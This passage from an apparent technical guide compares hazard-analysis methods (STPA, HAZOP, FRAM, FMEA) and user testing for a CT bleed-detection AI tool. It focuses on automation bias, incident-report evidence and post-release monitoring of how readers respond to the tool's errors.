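Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a theory of accidents in which safety depends both on whether a system's parts work and on how people and software control it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for applying that theory during design.

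Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the CT tool, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury, and there are three hazards:

- H1: Doctors treat a bleeding patient as if there were no bleed.
- H2: Doctors treat a patient without a bleed as if there were one.
- H3: A bleeding patient waits too long for treatment.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For the CT tool, it contains four controllers:

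| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | CT tool | Sets the threshold | Readers' complaints about false flags |
| CT tool | Order of the reading list | Moves flagged scans up | Scan images |
| Reader | Treating doctor's decision | Signs a report | Images, flags, scores and, rarely, the patient's outcome |
| Treating doctor | Patient | Gives or withholds drugs, operates, discharges | Report, symptoms, test results |

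A flag counts as information, not a command, because the reader decides what to report. Confusing the two usually matters little. The *STPA Handbook* says that analysts who do so will reach the same scenarios at a later step.

The last column shows a bias in the feedback that reaches the administrator. Readers complain about the false flags they see, but nobody complains about a missed bleed that nobody noticed, so the feedback will nearly always favour a higher threshold. The use-error table has a row for an administrator who raises the threshold, but it doesn't show why the administrator is likely to raise it.

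In the third step, analysts take each control action and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen, shown here for signing a report:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Reader does not sign a report when a bleeding patient is waiting for treatment | H3 |
| Provided | Reader signs a report of bleeding when the scan shows none | H2 |
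| Too early, too late or out of order | Reader signs off an unflagged scan before viewing every image, when the tool has missed a bleed | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because signing has no duration | – |

Each entry has to state the actual condition that makes the action dangerous. "Reader signs off a scan because they trust the tool" would be wrong at this step because it leaves out the bleed and gives a belief, which belongs in the next step.

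The *STPA Handbook* describes STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts must keep an unsafe action on the list even if someone would probably catch it. For example, "Tool does not move up a scan that shows a bleed" stays however good the radiologists are. This avoids the guesswork behind FMEA's detection scores.

Analysts then turn each unsafe action into a constraint, such as "Reader must not sign off an unflagged scan before viewing every image". This would be a design requirement for software, but it only repeats the instructions a radiologist already has, so the fourth step, finding causes, matters more here.

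The *STPA Handbook* traces a controller's false beliefs to information that is wrong, misinterpreted or ignored, late or never received, or nonexistent. The last cause applies to the reader who signs off too early, because nothing in the control structure tells readers which bleeds the tool has missed. The hospital could send them a monthly list of missed bleeds that were found later. The safeguard in the use-error table, recording a first impression, doesn't give readers this information.

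### Why an unsafe action can seem right

France (2017) notes in a master's thesis supervised by Leveson that STPA gives analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do, and proposes an extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, to provide it. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) apply the extension to pilots recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. They aim to understand why an unsafe action may have seemed appropriate at the time.

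Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, show how the extension works. One of their unsafe actions is that the driver doesn't brake when the parking system fails to react to an obstacle. They look for three kinds of cause:

- The driver has a false belief about the system's state (including its mode), its behaviour or the surroundings. For example, the driver thinks the system will brake.
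- The belief has not kept up with events. For example, the system switched itself off and the driver didn't notice, or noticed but didn't understand.
- The driver's beliefs are correct but the decision is unsafe. For example, the driver sees the obstacle and knows the system hasn't reacted, but is still waiting for it to act.

Applied to a reader who signs off an unflagged scan too early, the same prompts might give these causes:

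| What the analyst examines | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Belief about the tool's state | Reader thinks the threshold is still 0.4 after it has switched to 0.7 |
| Belief about the tool's behaviour | Reader thinks the tool finds thin bleeds as reliably as large ones |
| Belief about the patient | Reader doesn't know that the patient takes blood thinners |
| How the belief formed | Reader never hears about the bleeds that the tool missed |
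| Decision | Reader knows the tool misses bleeds but expects a consultant to read the scan again in the morning |

The reader in the last row already understands the tool, and a better display wouldn't help. The hospital would need to arrange a prompt second reading or make clear that there won't be one.

Green and colleagues also separate believing that no pedestrian is there from knowing that one can't tell, because the second may prompt the driver to check. Replacing the CT tool's blank display with "not analysed" is meant to produce the second state of mind, though the experiment with withheld predictions suggests it won't always work.

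*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) divides belief formation into perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels in Endsley's model of situation awareness. When the CT tool's threshold rises at eight in the evening, the reader may not see the new number, may see it but think only of fewer false alarms, or may understand it but not think ahead to the unflagged scans at the end of the list. Of these three failures, a chime would help only with not seeing the number.

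These prompts don't show which sequence of events leads to a false belief about a mode. To find that sequence, a team can run a model of the machine alongside a model of the user's beliefs, as in the car example.

France argues that the extension can be used to compare designs. Green and colleagues did this for four versions of the parking system. The simplest only steered, while the most automated also braked, changed gear, accelerated and responded to obstacles. The number of unsafe actions by the computer rose from 5 to 28, but the number by the driver hardly changed (42, 41, 38 and 44). These are counts of possible errors, not of how often drivers make them, but they are a good reason not to assume that automation reduces the number of errors a person can make.

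*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that the extension places the human at the top of the control structure, which fits a person who supervises a machine. But the CT tool determines which scans the reader sees first, so an analyst who simply draws the reader above the tool could overlook the tool's influence on the reader.

### Where person and machine exchange information

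Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the points where a person and a machine exchange information. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram with a separate lane for each participant.
2. Mark every point where the person and the machine interact.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each interaction.
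4. Reword each failure to fit the application.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In the diagram, the person and the machine each go through a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what they have observed), deciding and acting. The two loops may run at different speeds. They connect where one side observes something the other has produced.

The general failure modes come from two "lenses". The human-intent lens compares what the user means to do with what the designer intended, and sorts the result into use, misuse, abuse or disuse. The machine-behaviour lens consists of six questions about the output. The answers below are for the CT tool:

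| Property | Question | CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It misses 5 of 50 bleeds |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Most of the missed bleeds are thin |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A score of 0.51 produces a flag and 0.49 a blank |
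| Uncertainty | Does the system report how confident it is? | Only on flagged scans |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up near the limits of the design? | It misses more bleeds on images from a new scanner |

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

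In one failure that Larwood and colleagues identify, the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the system, which is disuse. The controller may instead accept a recommendation without understanding it, which Larwood and colleagues class as misuse. They trace the failure back to two possible causes: data near the limits of what the system can handle, and an order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

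The CT table already has separate rows for readers who accept false flags and readers who dismiss true ones. The lenses also show that the same machine fault can lead to either error, depending on the reader and the night.

The stability question leads to an error missing from the table. Suppose a patient with a small bleed has two scans in one night. The first scores 0.51 and gets a flag, while the second scores 0.49 and gets none. A reader who compares the two displays may conclude that the bleed has gone. Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching a signal on and off, as a remedy for such instability. The CT tool could keep flagging a patient's later scans until the score falls below, say, 0.4.

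The method works less well when no output appears. An activity diagram has an arrow for each piece of information, and a team could easily draw one for a flag but none for a blank display. The analysis would then omit what the reader infers from the blank display, which is the most dangerous inference.

One of their suggested safeguards, monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, has a similar limit. In the example with 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans, a reader who accepts every flag will soon stand out because 95 of the 140 flags are false. But a reader who agrees with all 860 blank displays will appear to perform very well, because 855 of them are correct.

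### Guide words and ordinary variation

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, starts from a task list, as a use-error table does. Analysts classify each of the smallest steps as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has its own list of possible errors. For every credible error, analysts record the consequence, any later step where someone could recover from it, a rough likelihood and a remedy.

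The errors listed for checks include making the right check on the wrong object. With the CT tool, a reader who has yesterday's scan open beside today's could check the new flag against the old images. The software could prevent this by showing each flag only on its own scan.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise, usually with five or six analysts and a leader (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). The team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than" to each part of a design to imagine how it could depart from what the designers intended. In a human HAZOP, the team applies them to the steps of a task.

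Applying the HAZOP guide word "part of" to the step "examine the flagged scan" identifies a case where the reader confirms the coloured bleed, stops looking and misses a second bleed elsewhere. No row of the CT table covers this case because the team wrote the rows as if a flag were either right or wrong, and this flag is right but incomplete. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA, which matters when half the team are clinicians.

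Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from everyday work rather than from errors. Analysts identify the functions that make up the work and describe each one's inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then consider how each function normally varies and how several ordinary variations could combine to cause trouble.

In the use-error table, the safeguard against long waits is that the software moves up any scan after 30 minutes. Suppose 40 scans arrive together on a busy night and each takes five minutes to read. About 14% of scans are flagged, so the trainee reads six flagged scans first, which takes 30 minutes. The other 34 then reach the limit together, and the software moves them all up, which could put them ahead of the next flagged scan to arrive. The safeguard works for a single forgotten scan but fails on a busy night like this,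 when it is most likely to matter, even though the trainee and the software have both done what they should.

### Running FMEA and STPA on the same system

Several teams have applied both FMEA and STPA to the same system. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a system that warns drivers of a collision and then brakes. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) analyses a text-to-image generator at several stages. Pawlicki and colleagues (2016) studied radiosurgery, which aims precise beams of radiation at a small target. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that study.

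| System | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 21 hazards | 22 hazards |
| Image generator, preparing training data | 22 failure modes | 22 unsafe control actions |
| Image generator, combining it with filters | 14 failure modes | 16 unsafe control actions |
| Radiosurgery | 132 failure modes | 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios |

Sulaman and colleagues also compared the two lists and report 13 hazards that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. But their item-by-item comparison matches only 11 of STPA's 22 hazards to FMEA hazards. Two of those 11 were so broad that each matched two FMEA hazards, which brings the number of matched FMEA hazards to 13. STPA therefore found 9 hazards that FMEA did not if one subtracts the matched FMEA hazards from STPA's total, or 11 if one subtracts the matched STPA hazards.

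The radiosurgery figures are even harder to compare. STPA produced fewer items than FMEA if we count unsafe actions, but more than three times as many if we count causal scenarios. Other teams' radiosurgery FMEAs in the same review list between 99 and 409 failure modes. These teams differ in their treatments, their clinics and how finely they divide their work into steps.

The individual findings are more informative than the totals. Both of Rismani and colleagues' analyses showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including those from particular social groups. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. That problem arises between two groups of people, as does the administrator's one-sided information about the CT tool's threshold.

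Neither method found any human-error hazards in the collision-avoidance system. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver fails to respond. The STPA analyst listed a missing warning but rated it negligible because automatic braking would take over if everything else worked. The *STPA Handbook* rejects that kind of reasoning. Using STPA therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will study the person in the loop.

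The effects of the analyst and the method are also difficult to separate in these studies. In the collision-avoidance study, one person did the FMEA and another did the STPA. In the image-generator study, the same researcher led both, so ideas from one analysis could have carried over to the other.

Two other comparisons favour methods that come from Leveson's theory. Teikari's review for the Finnish research centre VTT reports that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. *Tenerife Accident Analysis* (Ozturk, Sakalli and colleagues, 2023) applies FMEA, fault trees and CAST, a relative of STPA for investigating accidents, to the Tenerife airport disaster. CAST identified the most causes, but the analysts already knew how the accident had happened. A team designing a new device would not have that kind of knowledge.

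These studies support using more than one method, since each list contained items that the other lacked. They don't show which method prevents more harm. To find out, several teams would have to apply each method to the same device, and researchers would then have to check which predicted problems occurred.

### Time, expertise and priorities

Estimates of how long STPA takes vary widely. Rismani and colleagues' lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each single-stage FMEA or STPA, but these were demonstrations, not full analyses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and says it needs experts. By contrast, *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of how people interact with a four-wheel-drive system, which found STPA much faster than the alternatives.

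STPA can be worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Finding the service's defects earlier through this analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is Google's own judgement in hindsight, but even one major incident could cost far more than the engineers' time.

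Hospitals may struggle to find people qualified to run an STPA. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists with hazard-analysis experience led the STPA of a radiotherapy system, working with a clinical team of two more physicists and two radiation therapists. Analysts also need human-factors knowledge. Harrington argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that analysts without it may miss critical unsafe interactions, and proposes a process to help them.

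STPA also has no step for ranking its findings. In the radiosurgery study, eight of the 132 failure modes had a risk priority number above 300, which gave the team a short list to start with, but it had no such list for the 472 causal scenarios from STPA. The ranking may have been poor, given the weaknesses of these scores, but a hospital can't act on 472 scenarios at once. For the CT tool, a team could rank unsafe actions by how often their context occurs, using the scan counts it already has from testing the model.

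The results of any method depend on who applies it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system, and that there is no answer key to show which is right. A team can benefit from these differences by having two people analyse the CT tool separately and then combine their lists.

Some teams now ask language models for a first draft of the analysis. Siddique cites studies in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote, and in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. Newer models may do much better, but Siddique's main concern is that engineers who check a draft will stop looking for what it left out, because checking is a bounded task with visible progress and searching for omissions has no obvious end. Siddique assumes,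 but has not measured, that engineers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

An engineer with an AI-written hazard table is in much the same position as a radiologist with a flagged scan. One of Siddique's remedies is for the engineer to complete an analysis alone and then ask the AI what is missing, which is similar to the safeguard in the CT table.

### Adding two columns to the table

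A team that doesn't want to learn a new method could add two columns to its use-error table. One would give the state of the model's output, and the other would describe how much the reader has come to rely on it. The findings from the other methods provide a test of whether these columns would be enough:

| Finding | Would the two columns lead to it? |
|---|---|
| Reader signs off a scan too early when the tool has missed a bleed | Yes |
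| Reader doesn't know that the threshold has risen | Yes, if the team lists each setting |
| Reader confirms one bleed and misses a second | Yes, if the team lists "right but incomplete" as a state |
| Flag disappears between two scans of the same patient | Unlikely, because each row describes one output |
| Reader expects a consultant to read the scan again | Unlikely, because the reader is relying on a colleague |
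| Administrator hears only about false flags | No, because the administrator doesn't judge scans |
| Thirty-four scans reach the waiting limit together | No, because nobody has misjudged an output |

The wider table works well when one reader judges one output, which covers much of automation bias and misread confidence, but poorly when the problem involves several scans or several people. The team could record all seven findings in the table once someone had thought of them, so the limitation is what the columns prompt people to look for.

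Adding columns to the table would help. For example, a column for how users would learn that a belief was mistaken might reveal that readers never hear about missed bleeds. But the team would then be doing much of the work of STPA without the control structure, the drawing that shows how people and machines influence each other. For a device as simple as the CT tool, drawing the control structure first and then filling in the table would probably take less effort than adding columns until the table did the same job.

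The results would also fit the FDA's format for a use-related risk analysis. An unsafe control action becomes a use error, and the context that makes it dangerous becomes part of the hazardous situation. The causes, STPA's main contribution here, would need a separate record.

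## How the tables compare with tests and incident reports

A use-error table is a forecast of what people will do wrong. Researchers have checked these forecasts by having two teams analyze the same process, by comparing tables with incident reports, and by watching people work with planted errors. Much of the evidence comes from hospital FMEAs that cover a whole care process rather than a single device.

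### Two teams, one process

In 2009, two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists (Westgard, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, 2012). One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, but only nine matched.

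The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Each team found about a third of the failures on the other's list. If each also found a third of all possible failures, the total would be about 147, of which the two lists together contain 83. This estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of. Obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

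A second analysis is therefore worth having, but it takes a lot of staff time. Westgard cites an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical FMEA in health care, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. Even one analysis can be hard to arrange. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff in a Finnish children's department proposed 19 processes for analysis and completed eight, with lack of time ruling out seven of the others.

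### Matching rows to incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic tables with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. A team that asks what could go wrong when a nurse gives a dose can easily overlook the possibility that the nurse never gives it. Similarly, a team assessing the CT tool might consider how a reader could misjudge an image but not that the reader could skip it.

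Three radiotherapy departments have made similar comparisons. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) covers the planning of treatments that aim high doses at a small tumour. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes how a German hospital connected an FMEA to a new incident-reporting system.

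| Study | Reported incidents | Incidents the FMEA had foreseen | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 37 | 22 | 59% |

Yang and colleagues' FMEA missed 13 of the 33 failures that staff had reported, or 39%. They give a lower figure, 17%, because they count the 13 against 76 failures, including 43 that the FMEA listed and nobody had reported.

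Many of the missed incidents were minor. Nine of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team had not foreseen were delays or problems with appointment times, and those that Yang and colleagues' team missed were less severe than the failures it had listed. But Kornek and colleagues found that the rows they added after incidents had RPNs similar to those of the original rows. In one new row, a clerk creates a second record for a patient who has already had radiotherapy, so staff may not know about the earlier dose.

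The shares in the table may also overstate how well the analyses anticipated incidents. In three of the four studies, the incidents were already on file, so team members could have remembered some of them while writing their rows. Only Kornek and colleagues collected reports after completing the analysis.

A vague row also matches more incidents than a precise one. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team recorded "planner produces an undeliverable plan" as a single failure, although many different mistakes could cause it. If rows were judged by how many incidents they match, "Reader over-relies on the tool" would score very well for the CT tool, even though it gives the team little to act on.

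The scores were less reliable than the lists. The antibiotic teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. In the lung study, team members first scored 34 failures separately. Their scores for half of these differed by more than five points on at least one of the three 10-point scales. They then agreed on a single figure for each score, and the finished table does not record the disagreement.

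Incident reports are a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records, and another study in which staff reported only 1% of prescribing errors. A row that matches no report may describe an error that is rare, one that existing safeguards prevent, or one that happens often but goes unreported. Kornek and colleagues had this problem with 12 of their original 23 rows, which matched no report.

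None of these comparisons shows whether making a table reduces harm. The Finnish teams planned 52 corrective actions, but Färlin-Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant

Researchers have repeatedly analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated tool whose users have to check its output. Developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, it outlines tumours and organs on a CT scan (contouring) and then designs a radiotherapy plan. Clinicians enter the prescription, approve the scan and review the result.

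The first FMEA covered one type of treatment for cervical cancer. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) found 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes. They also designed extra checks, including second algorithms that repeat some steps independently and questions that guide staff through a review. With these checks, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68.

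That improvement is an estimate. The team rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of previously undetected failures, respectively, would still go unnoticed, and converted those percentages into new detection scores. Nobody had yet tested whether clinicians would notice more errors.

The extra checks did not improve one important row, "no comprehensive review" by the physician, which kept an RPN of 300 (3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 10 for detection). The team could test the software on about 500 existing CT scans and count how often each type of failure occurred, and most never did. It had no similar count of how often physicians approve a plan without reviewing it properly.

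A second FMEA, published in 2022, covered the tool's full workflow and listed 290 failure modes, 126 of them unique to automation. The main concerns were again human errors: inadequate review before approval, reliance on the tool's own report, and omitted quality checks.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, then asked whether language models could find anything that the experts had missed. Team members used four models, all since superseded, to generate 190 candidates. They discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. The experts scored these without looking at the models' own scores. Three had an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in the 2022 study:

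| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check bypassed | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

All three concern who is responsible for checking the tool's work. Clinicians at two South African centres that use the tool considered them plausible, although both centres already assign the checks to particular staff. The clinicians agreed that people could become complacent if nobody was clearly responsible and they believed the tool had checked everything.

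The first row overlaps with one in the 2022 analysis, "necessary physics QA not performed", where QA means quality assurance. Nair and colleagues treat the two as different because the earlier row was about trusting the plan too much, while the new one is about assuming that the software or a colleague has done the check. Both would look the same to an observer, because nobody does the check in either case, but they need different safeguards. Naming a person responsible for the check could prevent the mistaken assumption but would do little about too much trust in the plan. The FDA's format for a use-related risk analysis has no column for causes, so a team could easily merge the two rows.

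The study also had no human comparison group. The two antibiotic teams had only about a third of their listed failures in common, so a second group of experts might also have found dozens of new rows for the planning tool. The models broadened the search, but the results don't show that they did so better than a new team would have.

The models were less useful for deciding what to fix first. They gave the 79 failure modes an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to notice. Neither set of scores has been compared with what happens in clinics.

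### What 266 incident reports contain

Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems, received reports of 266 safety events involving 25 devices that used machine learning. Manufacturers reported 241 of the events.

Problems with the data going into the device were the main cause of 218 events (82%). Usually the device had failed to capture any data, for example because a scanner stopped partway through. Another 28 events (11%) began inside the device, including 25 in which an algorithm produced a wrong or inaccurate result. Problems with how people used the device were the main cause of 18 events (7%).

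These shares depend heavily on one model of mammography machine, which accounted for 184 of the 266 events. Use problems could make up as much as 22% of the other 82.

Use problems accounted for 7% of all the events but 23% of those in which patients came to harm. Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%).

Part of that difference may come from the reporting rules. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could contribute to an injury, even if nobody was hurt. A use error without a malfunction or an injury may never reach the database. The reports therefore don't show that a use error is four times as likely as a device fault to cause harm.

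In five of the use problems, people having a heart attack checked themselves with a home device that records the heart's electrical activity. The device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", meaning it had found no irregular heartbeat. It could not detect heart attacks, a limitation noted in its labelling. One user, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed seeking care because the device "said nothing was wrong". The manufacturer attributed these events to use error. The output may well have been correct, but the users relied on it to judge whether they were having a heart attack.

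The categories also don't show everything users do. All 18 use problems were either mistakes in operating the device or uses that went against its instructions, and a radiologist who accepts a false flag has done neither. Each event went into one category according to its main cause, so an event in which a clinician followed a wrong output would probably count as an algorithm error. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often people follow wrong outputs.

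Most such cases would never become reports. Suppose the CT tool misses a thin bleed and a trainee reports the scan as clear. The FDA learns of the case only if the bleed is later found, someone checks what the tool displayed that night, and someone decides that the blank display was a device problem. If the tool was performing to specification, the manufacturer may see no malfunction to report.

More recent figures are consistent with this. By November 2024, the database held 489 reports on the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 458 were about malfunctions, 30 about injuries and one about a death. The reports concerned only 36 devices. The other 655 had no reports, but some of them may have misled users without anyone noticing.

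### Planting errors in a test

A seeded-error test can reveal these mistakes even if no one has reported them. Testers place errors among ordinary cases and watch whether participants notice. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test of the Radiation Planning Assistant, using errors from the tool's FMEA. Participants knew they were evaluating the tool's usability but not that some cases contained errors.

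The results can be set beside the detection scores in the FMEA, where a high score means that an error is hard to notice:

| Planted error | Detection score | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment | 2 | 2 of 4 trainee doctors |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 3 | 4 of 4 trainee doctors |
| Centre point for the beams in the wrong place | 3 | 5 of 5 radiation therapists |
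| Gaps in the outline of the target | 5 | 0 of 3 physicists |
| Part of the patient outside the scan | 8 | 5 of 5 radiation therapists |

The error rated easiest to detect got past half the participants, while everyone noticed the one rated hardest to detect. The comparison is imperfect because a detection score may allow for checks at several steps, and the test covered only one. Still, a team that relied on these scores would have prioritized the wrong error.

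The test also showed why people missed mistakes, which the scores could not do. The trainee doctors said the list of lymph nodes was so condensed that mistakes were easy to overlook. After the developers separated the left and right sides, five new trainees noticed every error. The physicists saw approving the outlines as a step needed to move the work along rather than as a check, and they did not feel entitled to question a physician's judgement. They still rated their confidence in using the tool at 4 out of 5.

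One radiation therapist named every error aloud and then, distracted, approved all the scans. A knowledge question would have given that therapist full marks.

The test left out the row that mattered most for automation bias, in which the tool draws the target wrongly and the reviewer accepts it. This error had the highest RPN, 270, of the seven chosen for testing. The researchers dropped it after the first physicist explained that checking the target was the physician's job. They planned to simulate it later in a test of the whole workflow.

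### How much 15 participants can show

The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each main group of users. If each participant sees one wrong output and a share p of users would follow it, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The pathology experiment described earlier found an automation bias rate of 7%. With p at 0.07, a test with 15 participants has about a 66% chance of showing the error at least once, so roughly one test in three would miss it.

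| Share of users who follow the wrong output | Chance of seeing it among 15 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 7% | 66% | 42 |
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 27% | 99% | 10 |

The last row uses the minimum rate for the same experiment, assuming the model was wrong in a quarter of the readings. Every planted case in a seeded test is an opportunity for error, so this higher rate may be the better guide.

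A test in which no one makes a use error is weak evidence of safety. If none of the 15 participants follows the wrong output, the true share of people who would follow it could still be about 18%, because at that rate a test of 15 people would give the same result 5% of the time. By the same calculation, the true rate of missed errors after the redesign could be 45%, even though all five trainees noticed everything. The redesign may not have caused the improvement. Two of the nine trainees missed the lymph-node error, and if the redesign had made no difference, there would still be a one in six chance that both were in the group tested before it.

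A bad result is much more informative than a good one. All three physicists missed the gaps in the outline, which would happen less than 5% of the time if fewer than 37% of physicists would miss them. This was enough to show that the developers could not rely on this step as a check, and the researchers stopped treating it as one.

Showing each participant more errors helps only if the same person may respond differently from case to case. With four wrong outputs each, 15 participants provide 60 trials. If every participant has a 7% chance of following each wrong output, the test has a 99% chance of revealing the problem. But if 7% of people always follow the tool and the rest never do, the chance stays at 66%, because each person's extra trials only repeat the first result.

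Extra errors also make the session less realistic. The CT tool misses a bleed about once in 200 scans, so at five minutes a scan, a participant would have to read for nearly 17 hours to encounter one miss at the normal rate. Even a 40-scan session with a single missed bleed has five times the normal rate of misses.

To measure automation bias, the team also needs a group that reads the same scans without the tool. Suppose four of 15 readers miss a bleed when the tool shows a blank display, and two of 15 miss it without the tool. If the display had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The team would need about 200 readers in each group, each reading one such scan, to reliably distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 10% one.

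Few manufacturers will recruit 400 radiologists for a test, but a test with 15 participants is still worth running because testers can ask anyone who follows a wrong output why they did so and then change the display. If nobody follows a wrong output, the team should record "0 of 15, true rate could be up to 18%" beside the safeguard instead of "passed".

### Monitoring after release

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can collect far more cases than any test provides. Kornek and colleagues let staff report incidents by choosing a row of the FMEA from a list of buttons, or "create a new issue" if no row fitted. Staff submitted 304 reports in about 15 months, and these led to 16 new rows. One of the new rows covered a research model that had outlined normal tissue as a tumour.

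The reports were less useful for correcting scores. Only one of the original occurrence scores changed, after staff had reported missing or mislabelled organ outlines dozens of times. Kornek and colleagues suggest querying databases automatically instead of waiting for reports. That would suit the CT tool, because the hospital already has the tool's output and the radiologist's report for every scan.

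The simplest figure to extract is the override rate, the share of flags that readers reject. In the example with 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans, 95 of the 140 flags are false, so a perfect reader would override 68% of all flags. At a hospital with 10 bleeds per 1,000 scans, a perfect reader would override 92%. Because the right override rate depends on how common bleeds are, a hospital can't judge its readers by a target from somewhere else.

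Two readers with the same override rate can also perform very differently. One may reject all 95 false flags and no true ones, while another rejects 75 false flags and 20 true ones. The rate is more useful for spotting change. If it falls from 68% to 55% over a year with the same software, threshold and mix of patients, readers may be checking less carefully, and someone should review the flags they accepted.

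To find out how readers respond when the tool is wrong, the hospital can calculate how often the original report agreed with the tool's known errors. For missed bleeds, this figure would replace the range of 10% to 55% that the team had to enter in the rewritten row of the CT table.

However, counting only known errors can underestimate how often readers agree with the tool when it is wrong. Suppose the tool misses 100 bleeds. Readers catch 60 of them, and the hospital knows about those at once because the report and the display disagree. Readers miss the other 40, and only 10 of these come to light later. The hospital then knows of 70 errors, and readers agreed with the tool on 10 of them, or 14%, although the true rate is 40%.

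Rereading a sample of unflagged scans avoids this problem if the second reader sees neither the tool's result nor the first report. A random sample would be slow, because only five of the 860 unflagged scans in the example show bleeding. But three of those five are among the 60 scans that scored just below the threshold, from 0.4 to 0.49. If the hospital rereads only those 60, it will find about one missed bleed in every 20 scans instead of one in 172.

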